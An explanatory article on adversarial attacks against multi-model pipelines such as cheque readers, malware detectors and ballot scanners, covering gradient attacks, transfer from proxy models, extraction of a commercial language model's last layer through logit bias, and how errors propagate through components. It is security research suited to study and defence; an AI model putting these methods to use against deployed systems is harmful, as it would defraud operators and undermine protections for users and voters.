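# Adversarial attacks on systems of several models when the attacker can copy only one component

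## What does it mean to have a proxy for only part of a system?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Researchers demonstrated the effect on spam filters in 2004 and on deep neural networks in 2013. In images, a change too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier assign the object to another class.

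Much of the research since then attacks one model at a time, but deployed services often chain several. A bank may use one model to find the amount on a cheque and another to turn the handwriting into digits. An antivirus product may compare a file with known malware, then pass it to a model that inspects its contents, then to a model that analyses what it does when it runs. In such a composed system, or pipeline, the output of one component becomes the input of another. Earlier components are upstream, and later ones are downstream. An attacker often has a good copy of one component but no comparable copy of the rest. The question is when an input made using that one copy also changes the pipeline's final output.

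### Attacking a single model

The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning*, separates targeted attacks, which seek one chosen wrong output (a cheque for 25 that reads as 100), from untargeted attacks, which seek any wrong output. Both would be trivial without a limit on the alteration, since the attacker could swap the picture for another. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow. For images, a common budget is 4/255 per pixel, so on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a pixel that starts at 120 may end anywhere from 116 to 124. Programs need a different kind of budget, because changing arbitrary bytes can break them. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a three-stage detector and attacked it. One variant of the attack added 0.5 to 1.5 kilobytes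 to the end of a malicious file, which leaves the file's behaviour unchanged.

Within the budget, the attacker searches with gradients. A neural network is a function of its input, and calculus gives the direction in which each pixel should move to push the output where the attacker wants it. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, goes like this:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
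2. Compute the loss, a number for how far the model's output is from the desired wrong one, and the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel a small step, say 1/255, in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge (the "projection"), and return to step 2.

After ten steps in one direction, the pixel that started at 120 would reach 130, so the projection limits it to 124. In an untargeted attack, the attacker instead increases the loss on the correct answer.

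Computing the gradient in step 2 requires the model's weights, the numbers set by training. NIST calls an attacker with full knowledge of a model white-box, one with little or no knowledge black-box, and anyone in between gray-box. A black-box attacker who can send queries can work without the weights in two ways. The first is to observe how the model's answers change from query to query, and use those changes to estimate the gradient or to search without it. According to NIST, recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The second is to run the four steps on a proxy (many papers say surrogate or substitute), a model whose weights the attacker does have, and send the result to the deployed model in the hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it works there too.

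### Two models in a row

The simplest composed system has two components and can be written as y = h2(h1(x)), where h1 processes the input x and h2 turns the result into the final output y. In *Keep on Swimming*, Collado and Stangl (2024) used this notation for the cheque reader, in which h1 finds and crops the amount and h2 reads the digits. Their attacker can query both models but can feasibly build a proxy only for h2. They explain that the attacker may lack the computing power or query allowance to imitate h1, or may know too little about it, while h2 is more accessible or has public weights.

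They call this partial proxy access. They study an attacker who has a copy of the last model, but the term is more useful when applied to any composed system in which the attacker has proxies for only some components.

If both models are differentiable, then by the chain rule the gradient of the loss with respect to x is a product of two factors: the gradient of the loss with respect to h1's output, and the Jacobian of h1, a table of how each number in that output responds to each number in x. Step 2 needs both factors, but a proxy for h2 supplies only the first and a proxy for h1 only the second. Collado and Stangl describe the difficulty more concretely. Suppose an alteration δ fools h2 when the attacker adds it to the cropped image. Once the attacker pastes δ into the full cheque, h1 may crop at slightly different coordinates, and h2 then no longer receives the original crop plus δ.

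The pasting works only if the output of h1 is the same kind of object as its input, an image for an image or a text for a text. If h1 turned the picture into a list of abstract features, the attacker could not paste the altered list back into the picture.

### Weights, queries and knowing that a component exists

"Access" to a component can mean that the attacker has its weights, can query it, or only knows that it exists. An attacker often has some of these without the others. Ponte and colleagues define one attacker who has extracted the detector's static model (which inspects a file without running it) but does not know that a filter of malware signatures stands in front of it. Another attacker has the signatures but does not know of any model behind them. Even the attacker with the static model's weights lacks its decision thresholds, the scores at which the system declares a file harmful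 or harmless. That attacker has to guess them, and Ponte and colleagues assume a guess that would produce a 1% false alarm rate on outside data.

Querying a system is also different from querying a component. Someone who submits a file to a virus scanner may get back only a verdict, with no sign of which component produced it. Collado and Stangl's attacker learns more, because they can see which crop h1 returns for a limited number of queries. The conference abstract of *Keep on Swimming* calls this setting "greybox". The label is correct but would fit the malware attackers equally well, so for composed systems it helps to state what the attacker holds for each component.

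### What makes a component proxy-able

Collado and Stangl call a component "proxy-able" if an attacker can copy it well enough at acceptable cost. The surest proxy is the component itself, which an attacker can obtain when a developer publishes a model's weights and a company installs the model unchanged. The attacker's copy is then exact, so an attack on that component does not have to transfer between different models.

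A company may instead take a public pretrained model and train it further on its own data, which gives the attacker access to a model closely related to the deployed one. Developers use fewer base models than the number available suggests. The newsletter Technically reports that the ATOM Project, which tracks open models, found that about 70% of new models derived from existing ones between late 2023 and March 2026 were based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family. That figure covers models that developers made, and commercial products may use a different mix, but Qwen is a reasonable first guess for an attacker who doesn't know the base model.

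Attackers can also train a proxy if the training data are public. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of how one attack can assist another, lists four factors that help an attack carry over from a copy to the original: overlap with the target's training data, similar data distributions, similar function and similar architecture. Attackers mostly can't get the training data for large language models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with its full data recipe. Data are easier to get for small specialised components. The least informed attacker in Ponte and colleagues' study downloads a malware classifier that other people trained on EMBER, a public dataset of features from Windows programs.

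Partial proxy access can also result simply from how a vendor divides a system between the user's computer and the cloud. Antivirus vendors install signatures and static models on their customers' computers, as Ponte and colleagues point out, and may keep the slower analysis of running programs in the cloud. A determined attacker can extract what is on the computer but not what is in the cloud.

Finally, an attacker can imitate a component by querying it and training a substitute on its outputs. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) sent 800 queries to each of two classifiers, one hosted by Amazon and one by Google, and trained a simple substitute for each. Adversarial examples made on the substitutes fooled the Amazon classifier 96.19% of the time and the Google classifier 88.94% of the time. Duddu and colleagues observe that searching for an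 adversarial example by trial and error also produces queries and outputs, which the attacker usually discards but someone else could use to train a copy.

### How much can queries extract?

A copy of a model can be judged by its accuracy or its fidelity. A copy with high accuracy performs as well as the original on ordinary inputs. A copy with high fidelity gives the same outputs as the original on every input, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) specifies that this includes adversarial inputs. An attacker needs accuracy to build a rival product, but needs something closer to fidelity for a dependable proxy.

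In the best-documented high-fidelity attack on a commercial language model, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered only the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. As *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* explains, a language model turns a prompt p into a list of d numbers, g(p), and multiplies it by a matrix W to get one score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The vocabulary runs to tens of thousands of tokens and d is far smaller, so every list of scores is a combination of the same d columns of W. An attacker who collects the scores for more than d prompts can find d by using singular value decomposition, a standard procedure, to count the independent directions they contain. The same procedure yields W itself, up to an unknown d × d matrix that no amount of querying can fully determine.

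OpenAI's programming interface returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it let users add a bias to tokens of their choice. Carlini and colleagues used this bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a fixed reference token, then measured how each token's log-probability differed from the reference's. They found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, both of which OpenAI confirmed. Extracting the full matrices cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage in queries. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, they extracted only the width and estimated that the matrix would cost around $2,000.

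OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Progress below the last layer has been slow. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to those layers, and Khilar's *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) offers a reason. In a toy network, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in a matrix beneath the last layer could change without altering any output, so no set of queries could determine them. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) is more encouraging for the attacker because it studies how to recover the weights of attention, the central operation in these models, from outputs alone. But the analysis covers a simplified setting, and the researchers see no immediate implications.

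A stolen last layer cannot serve as a proxy for finding adversarial examples, because without g there is no path from the scores back to the prompt, and so no gradient to follow. Collado and Stangl suggest that leaks of this kind, combined with their own method, could allow attacks on closed systems, but this is still only a suggestion. However, the attacker does not need the true weights. If two image models give identical outputs on every image near a given one, their gradients at that image are also identical, even if the models differ internally. Khilar's hidden parameters keep a vendor's weights secret but do not prevent an attacker from making a good functional imitation.

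### Similar capability, different gradients

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are now close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each open model and the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite of capability tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

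Having enough hardware to run a language model with a similar capability score does not guarantee an attacker even a rough proxy for almost any closed model. A capability index measures how good a model's answers are, while a gradient measures how the answer changes when the input changes slightly. Two functions can have nearly the same values but very different gradients. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a smooth function f(x) never changes its value by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by as much as 10. An attacker who followed the slope of one function would often move in the wrong direction on the other.

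Early evidence on how closely real models resemble each other in this respect was very uneven, with proxies ranging from excellent to nearly useless. Papernot and colleagues trained several types of model on the same 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and all of them learned the task at least reasonably well. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial examples made on a logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. A deep neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of adversarial examples, depending on which model the attacker had used to make them. The alterations made on the decision tree were about a tenth the size of the others, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

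Training one model on another's outputs may bring their gradients closer together as well as their scores. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Moonshot trained an earlier Kimi model partly on outputs from Anthropic's Claude, though he thought this was far from the whole explanation for its quality. According to Duddu and colleagues, attacks should transfer better between models that compute more similar functions, but benchmark scores can't show whether Kimi is a better proxy for Claude than its rivals are. Many components in deployed pipelines are also well behind the frontier. For a text reader or a cropping model, whether the vendor started from a public model probably matters much more than how many days separate Kimi from Claude.

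### The hypothesis

Collado and Stangl conclude that if composed systems "inherit the vulnerability of the most 'proxy-able' model", then serious unpatched weaknesses already exist in systems built on large pretrained models. Their evidence for the condition is limited to one pipeline and 20 cheques, on which their attack succeeded 80% of the time using a copy of only the last model.

The claim has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that a good proxy for one component lets the attacker sometimes succeed against the whole system, which few people would dispute. Under the strong reading, the attacker does about as well against the whole system as against the copied component alone. For example, if 90% of attacks fool the component in isolation (component success), roughly 90% also change the system's final output as intended (end-to-end success). The strong reading is the one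 worth testing, because it would let a defender judge a whole pipeline by its most easily copied component.

Tests of one component may misjudge the security of the whole system in either direction. Ponte and colleagues note that upstream components can weaken an alteration before it reaches the tested component, so the tests make the system look less secure than it is. They also note that an attacker can concentrate on the inputs that happen to get past every component, in which case the tests make the system look more secure than it is.

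The attacker's task depends largely on where the copied component sits. If it comes last, the attacker knows exactly what input h2 must receive but has to get that input through h1 intact. If it comes first, as when a public image encoder feeds a private language model, the attacker can steer what h1 passes on but has to guess how h2 will respond.

A router or filter differs from other components because its output decides which of them run. An attacker who fools it can therefore bypass other components without having to fool them. Gmail, for example, uses a file-type model to choose the scanner for an attachment. In one version of Ponte and colleagues' detector, a file that the static model scores as very probably harmless is let through without any analysis of its behaviour.

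An agent is a system in which a model's outputs are actions, such as clicking a link or sending a message. Its components run repeatedly, and each action changes what they receive next. One altered input can therefore affect components that never processed it directly, several steps later, but the agent also has more chances to detect that something is wrong.

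## Why does an attack made on one model work on another?

Unless the attacker's proxy is an exact copy of the deployed component, an attack made on the proxy has to transfer to the component. It isn't obvious that it should, because the two models have different gradients. A short calculation gives the conditions under which the attack transfers, but researchers still disagree about why separately trained models so often meet them.

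### The first-order calculation

The derivation comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* Call the deployed model the target. Let ℓ(x) be its loss on the correct answer and g the gradient of that loss at the input x. For a small alteration δ,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · g,

where the dot product δ · g multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The attacker doesn't know g, only the proxy's gradient ĝ. Suppose the budget is an L2 budget e, which limits the length of δ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The attacker then spends all of it in the direction of ĝ, so δ = e ĝ/‖ĝ‖, and

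rise in the target's loss ≈ e × ‖g‖ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of ĝ cancels out, so only the proxy's direction matters.

Suppose an input has two pixels and the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. The loss starts at −2, and the target's answer flips when the loss passes zero. A white-box attacker needs a budget of 2/5 = 0.4. If an attacker's proxy has the gradient (1, 0), the cosine of the angle θ between the two gradients is 3/5 = 0.6. The same budget raises the loss by only 0.4 × 5 × 0.6 = 1.2, to −0.8, and the attack fails. This attacker needs a budget of 2/(5 × 0.6), or about 0.67. In general, an attacker with a proxy needs 1/cos θ times the white-box budget. If the proxy's gradient is (4, −3), the cosine is zero and, to a first approximation, no budget is large enough.

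With a per-pixel budget such as 4/255, the attacker moves every pixel by the full amount, up or down according to the sign of ĝ. So only the signs of ĝ have to match those of the target's gradient, and they matter most at the pixels where the target's gradient is large. In the example, an attack computed from a proxy with the gradient (4, 3) would work exactly as well as one computed from the target.

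Demontis and colleagues explain transfer with three factors. The formula contains two of them, the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the proxy's gradient. The third is the variability of the proxy's loss surface, or how much the loss at a given point would change if the attacker had trained the proxy on a different sample of the same kind of data. If it would change a lot, the attack may find a point where the loss is high only for this particular proxy.

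Demontis and colleagues tested the three factors on handwritten eights and nines, training the target and proxy on separate sets of 5,900 images. They trained a complex and a simple version of each type of model, using stronger regularisation (a restriction that keeps the learned function smooth) for the simple one. Simple targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool than complex targets of the same type. Simple models were also better proxies on average, even when the attacker had only a fifth of the training data. Transferred attacks came closer to matching the damage of white-box attacks when the two models' gradients were better aligned. The main results also held for Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to an app, up to a limit of 30.

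Random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, were much more robust to the malware attack than to the image attack. One tree classified an image as an eight if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the image attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes nearly every pixel a little will probably cross some such threshold in every tree. The malware attack changed only a few features and did not affect most of the trees.

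An attacker can't measure alignment without access to the target. Goodfellow (2018) notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that an attacker who trains a proxy on their own data relies partly on luck, while one who trains it to imitate the target's answers can improve the odds with more effort.

The alignment account does not easily explain why attacks transfer between large image classifiers. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Attacks transferred well between the networks, even though the cosines between their gradients were all close to zero. The number of dimensions probably explains part of this discrepancy. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically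 have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 would therefore look like zero in a table but be nearly twenty times the value expected by chance.

Liu and colleagues also made large alterations. Images that differed from the originals by less than 2 brightness levels (as a root mean square over pixels) could fool the proxy but didn't transfer well. The ones that did transfer differed by about 23. Under the 1/cos θ rule, a tenfold increase in the size of the alteration corresponds to a cosine of about 0.1, but the rule is a linear approximation and shouldn't be relied on over such a distance.

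Liu and colleagues' partial explanation is that the networks' decision boundaries, the surfaces where a model's answer changes, lie close together even though the gradients point in different directions.

### Shared boundaries and shared features

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distances between boundaries for models that read handwritten digits. Moving from an image in the attack's direction, they reached the proxy's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and a second neural network's boundary was only 0.32 from it. Their budget was 5, so an attack that used all of it crossed both boundaries. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network had undergone adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, but this was still much too small to stop the attack. An attack is therefore more likely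 to transfer if it uses the whole budget than if it stops at the smallest alteration that fools the proxy.

The attacker also has many directions to choose from. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if an alteration works whenever its cosine with the gradient is at least α, then up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions will work, or 25 when α is 0.2. For one pair of simple networks, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the proxy, about 25 of which also fooled the target. For a pair of convolutional networks, which are more common in image recognition, about 15 directions fooled the proxy and only 2 of those also fooled the target.

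Some of these shared directions come from the data. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of threes towards the average seven, and sevens towards the average three, without using any proxy. This lowered the accuracy of four types of model from at least 98% to between 39% and 76%.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) developed the idea that attacks transfer between models because of the data the models are trained on. It defines a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input x. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, so that it helps to predict the class. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker has altered every input, within the budget, to make y × f(x) as small as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.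 An example might be a faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats than of dogs. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same non-robust ones. An alteration that reverses those shared features will then fool both models.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a standard network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. Most of the labels look wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The slight alterations must therefore have carried information about the classes. The researchers then trained five network designs on a similar mislabelled dataset. Attacks made on the original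 network more often fooled the designs that had learned more from this dataset. The theory predicts this pattern, although five designs is a small sample.

These explanations are mostly compatible. Shared features would give models similar boundaries and align their gradients at least partly. The explanations differ on how general transfer should be. Similar data and high accuracy don't guarantee it, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with a constructed example. They changed two central pixels in images of threes and sevens so that the pixels had opposite signs in every three and the same sign in every seven. A quadratic model relied on this pattern, but a linear model couldn't, because it can't use the product of two pixels. Both models were easy to fool, but attacks on one didn't work on the other. On the unmodified digits, more than 60% of attacks had transferred between the same two types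 of model.

Not all adversarial examples use features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, citing adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran built not to transfer. A new model trained on them could not learn to classify well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. Liu and colleagues may have found one in the network VGG-16, whose region of correctly classified images contained a small hole that the other four networks lacked. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions the theory more broadly, on the grounds that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. The distinction matters to an attacker because a bug in the proxy is useless against a target that doesn't share it.

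### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

The first broad demonstrations of transfer used small images. Papernot and colleagues, who also attacked the Amazon and Google classifiers, trained models of the same type on separate sets of 10,000 images of digits. More than 94% of attacks transferred between logistic regressions, and at least 49% between deep networks. Attacks made on the logistic regression also fooled a majority vote of five different types of model 44% of the time.

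Liu and colleagues were the first to compare untargeted and targeted transfer at the scale of ImageNet. They used 100 photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly. Untargeted attacks made on one network fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time. Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, made the second network give that label for at most 4% of the images.

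An untargeted attack only has to push the image out of the region that the target model assigns to the correct class, and the boundary of that region was largely the same across the networks. Beyond the boundary, the next class differed between networks. In a two-dimensional slice of image space around one photograph, each network produced at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so an attacker who follows one gradient may never reach the label they want.

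Targeted and untargeted attacks are the same when there are only two classes, because the only wrong answer is the one the attacker wants. Getting a malware detector to classify a file as harmless is therefore an untargeted problem, which is easier than the targeted problem of getting a cheque for 25 read as 100.

### Using several proxies and varying the input

Optimising an attack too closely against a proxy can make it less effective on other models. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of published attacks under the same conditions, with ResNet-50 as the proxy and a budget of 16/255. One large gradient step fooled the proxy on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. Ten smaller steps fooled the proxy on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%, because the extra steps had fitted the alteration to peculiarities of the proxy.

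The usual remedies make the alteration less dependent on such peculiarities. One is momentum, where each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. Another is input variation, where the attacker computes each gradient on a randomly resized, shifted or otherwise transformed copy of the image. The table gives the success rates Wang and colleagues measured, including those for ViT, a vision transformer whose design differs greatly from the proxy's.

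| Attack made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten plain steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| With momentum, random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% |
| OPS, which combines many transformations and random perturbations | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

Input variation mainly requires more computation, since averaging over twenty transformed copies takes twenty gradients per step. The attacker computes these gradients on their own hardware and sends no extra queries to the target.

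The attacker can also attack several proxies at once by optimising against the average of their outputs. Liu and colleagues did this with four of their five networks and tested the resulting images on the fifth. The fifth network gave the attacker's chosen label for between 11% and 46% of images, depending on which network they left out. Untargeted attacks fooled it at least 94% of the time.

An idealised calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that each model's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, and that the private parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to one another. The cosine between any two of these gradients is 0.1. Averaging four of them preserves the shared part and partly cancels the private parts, so the average has a cosine of about 0.18 with the gradient of a fifth model. With sixteen proxies the cosine is 0.25, and it stays below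 0.32 however many are used.

The attacker has to find or train each added proxy, then compute another gradient for it at each step. Getting several proxies is easy for photograph classification, where there are many public models, but may be impossible for a specialised component with only one related public model. Making several models output a chosen label can also require a larger change to the image. Liu and colleagues' targeted images differed from the originals by about 30 brightness levels with four proxies, compared with 23 for one.

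### Stricter tests

Many of the high transfer rates come from large perturbation budgets and undefended targets. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used a budget of 4/255, a quarter of Wang and colleagues', and compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. LGV, an attack that produces many variants of a proxy by training it further, fooled the ordinary network almost 90% of the time and the adversarially trained one about 3%. Every other attack that relied on proxies, including two that also used queries, fooled the adversarially trained network between 1% and 4% of the time. Square, which uses queries but no proxy, fooled it 16% of the time.

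Wang and colleagues' success rates of about 40% against an adversarially trained model, even for weak attacks, seem to contradict this, but most of that 40% is probably the model's ordinary error rate. They count every wrong answer as a success, including those the model would have given without an attack, and adding momentum to the attack raised their rate only from 39.7% to 40.6%. Djilani and colleagues count only changed answers.

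Attackers can also use adversarially trained models as proxies. Against Swin-L, one of the most robust networks that Djilani and colleagues tested, they raised the success of the best attack from 1.26% to 12.55%, but against an ordinary ResNet-50 they reduced success by an average of 35 percentage points. Consistent with these results, the gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust proxies than with those of ordinary ones, even across very different designs.

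Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, concluded more generally from experiments on 36 models that adversarially trained proxies produce attacks that transfer better than those from standard proxies. The strength of the training might explain the disagreement. Djilani and colleagues chose extremely robust models and describe their results as complementary to earlier work on mildly robust ones. Until someone tests both kinds under the same conditions, an attacker who doesn't know how the vendor trained a component can't be sure which proxy to choose.

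### What a transfer rate leaves out

Researchers usually measure transfer by giving the altered input directly to the target model and recording its output. In a system of several models, other components may change the input before it reaches the target, and others may determine how the output is used.

*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) studies models that decide whether a voter has filled in the bubble next to a candidate's name. The attacker controls a ballot printer and adds a faint pattern to candidate A's empty bubble so that the model reads it as filled. The pattern must still work after the ballot is printed, scanned and passed through a second neural network that removes scanning noise. Acharya and colleagues printed and scanned 20,000 adversarial examples and found a larger gap between digital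 and physical results for black-box attacks than for white-box ones, so a transfer rate measured on digital images is a poor guide to the rate on printed ballots.

Even if the model misreads the bubble, the effect depends on the voter's choice and the counting rules. If the voter leaves the race blank, candidate A gains a vote. If the voter chooses candidate B, the system detects two filled bubbles and flags the ballot as improperly marked. In the worst case, officials discard the ballot, so candidate B loses a vote but candidate A doesn't gain one.

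## What must hold for an error in one component to reach the final output?

The ballot attack has to meet three conditions, and so does any other attack that works through one copied component of a pipeline:

1. Transfer (T): the altered input fools the deployed component when the component receives it directly.
2. Survival (S): enough of the alteration gets through the upstream components to fool the component in its place in the pipeline.
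3. No correction (N): the downstream components turn the component's error into the final output the attacker wants.

The probability of end-to-end success through that component is then

P(T) × P(S given T) × P(N given T and S).

Suppose an attacker makes 100 altered inputs, and 80 of them fool the deployed component directly. If half of those 80 survive the upstream components, 40 remain. If the downstream components fail to correct 60% of those 40, then 24 attacks succeed, a rate of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Under the strong reading of Collado and Stangl's hypothesis, the rate should be close to 0.8, which requires nearly all of the 80 to survive the upstream components and go uncorrected downstream.

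One of the factors drops out if the copied component is first or last in the system, because no earlier component can disturb an alteration before it reaches the first, and no later component can correct an error made by the last. If the attacker's copy is exact, P(T) is the success rate on the copy.

The product can also be too low, because it leaves out other ways to get a wrong answer. An alteration meant for the digit reader might shift the crop on a cheque for 125 so that it cuts off the first digit. The digit reader then correctly reads 25, but the system still outputs the wrong amount. Accidents like this help an attacker who will accept any wrong amount much more than one who wants a particular amount.

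### Why separately measured rates mislead

The formula uses a conditional survival rate, measured only among attacks that transfer. Testing each component alone measures survival among all attacks, so multiplying the separate results can give the wrong answer.

Suppose attacks transfer at a rate of 0.8, survive at 0.5 and escape correction at 0.6, with each rate measured separately. End-to-end success could then be anything from 0 to 0.5. Out of 100 attacks, 20 fail to transfer, 50 fail to survive and 40 are corrected. These 110 failures could stop every attack if they were spread across all 100. If the 50 attacks that survive also all transfer and escape correction, half of the attacks succeed.

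The true success rate is usually higher than the product of the average transfer and survival rates, because some inputs are easier to attack than others. Suppose half the cheques are easy to attack, with transfer and survival rates of 0.9 each, and the other half are hard, with rates of 0.1 each. Both rates average 0.5, so multiplying them predicts 25% success. The actual rate is 41%, nearly all of it from the easy cheques.

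When attacks vary in strength, multiplying the average transfer rate by the average survival rate can overestimate how many succeed. Strong alterations transfer better, but they may also be more likely to move a crop box or set off a filter. If half the attacks are faint, with a transfer rate of 0.2 and a survival rate of 0.9, and half are strong, with a transfer rate of 0.9 and a survival rate of 0.2, both rates average 0.55. Their product is about 30%, but only 18% of the attacks both transfer and survive to the final output.

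A tester can avoid the problem by running each attack through the whole pipeline and recording every component's output. But the measured rates apply only to the attack method tested, and another attacker may choose attacks that transfer less often but whose errors reach the final output more often when they do.

### The direction that a proxy for the last model misses

An attacker who has only the last model may also push the input in the wrong direction. For example, suppose the input x consists of two numbers. The upstream component h1 leaves the first number unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.1, so its Jacobian is diag(1, 0.1). The last model h2 computes the score 0.2 × (first number) + 1 × (second number), and its answer flips once the score rises by the margin, which is 1.

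If the attacker could alter h2's input directly, the smallest sufficient change would have an L2 length of 1/√(0.2² + 1²), or about 0.98. Nearly all of the change would be to the second number, because h2 is more sensitive to that number.

However, the attacker can alter only x. By the chain rule, the end-to-end gradient is h2's gradient multiplied by the (transposed) Jacobian of h1, which gives (1 × 0.2, 0.1 × 1) = (0.2, 0.1). The first number now affects the output more than the second. The gradient's length is about 0.22, so the best end-to-end attack needs a change of about 4.5. An attacker who knows h2 but not h1 would follow (0.2, 1) instead, put most of the change into the second number, which h1 shrinks, and need a change of about 7.3.

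| Attack | Change to the two numbers | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on h2's input | (0.19, 0.96) | 0.98 |
| On x, following the end-to-end gradient | (4, 2) | 4.5 |
| On x, following h2's gradient | (1.4, 7.1) | 7.3 |
| On x, so that h2 receives exactly (0.19, 0.96) | (0.19, 9.6) | 9.6 |

In the last row, the attacker ensures that h2 receives exactly the alteration that works best on it. The attacker has to make the second change ten times larger to compensate for h1, which is worse than letting the alteration arrive distorted.

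The ratio of 7.3 to 4.5 follows from the 1/cos θ rule for transfer, since the cosine between (0.2, 1) and (0.2, 0.1) is 0.61. The attacker's copy of h2 is perfect here, so the misalignment comes entirely from h1. h1 can cause complete misalignment without weakening any change. For example, if h1 rotated the two numbers by 90 degrees, every change would keep its length, but h2's gradient would be perpendicular to the end-to-end gradient, so following it would achieve nothing.

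Cropping is much easier to handle. A fixed crop copies some pixels and drops the rest, so multiplying by its transposed Jacobian puts each entry of h2's gradient back at the pixel it came from. Collado and Stangl therefore apply the chain rule correctly when they paste the altered crop back into the cheque, as long as the crop box does not move.

### How far a change can grow or shrink

Someone who doesn't know h1's Jacobian may still know how much h1 can stretch or shrink a change. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant. A function is k-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance ε never moves its output by more than kε. If h1 is k1-Lipschitz and h2 is k2-Lipschitz, then a change δ to x moves h1's output by at most k1‖δ‖, which moves h2's output by at most k2 × k1‖δ‖. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018)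 explains that the constants multiply, and the rule extends to any number of components. For a linear map, with L2 lengths, the smallest valid k is the largest singular value of its matrix, which is the most that the matrix stretches any vector. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the resulting product as an upper bound for whole networks.

This yields a certificate, a proof that no attack below a certain size can work. If the correct answer leads by a margin m, and the lead is a k-Lipschitz function of the input, no change shorter than m/k can change the answer. In the two-number example k1 is 1 and k2 is about 1.02, so the certificate rules out all attacks shorter than 0.98. This is well below the length of the shortest attack that works, which is 4.5. The bound is so low because the product of k1 and k2 covers the worst case, in which h1 best preserves the direction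 to which h2 is most sensitive, whereas here h1 shrinks that direction tenfold.

The bound is loose even for tiny networks. The absolute value function, for example, has a slope never steeper than 1. A two-layer network can compute it exactly, but the product of the layers' constants (under a per-entry limit on changes) is 2, and Huster and colleagues prove that no network of this type can compute the function with a smaller product. When they penalised the product while training a digit classifier, the certified region grew up to a point. After that, a heavier penalty only reduced accuracy, and extra layers helped little. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) had already pointed out that although a small bound rules out adversarial examples, a large one doesn't show that any exist.

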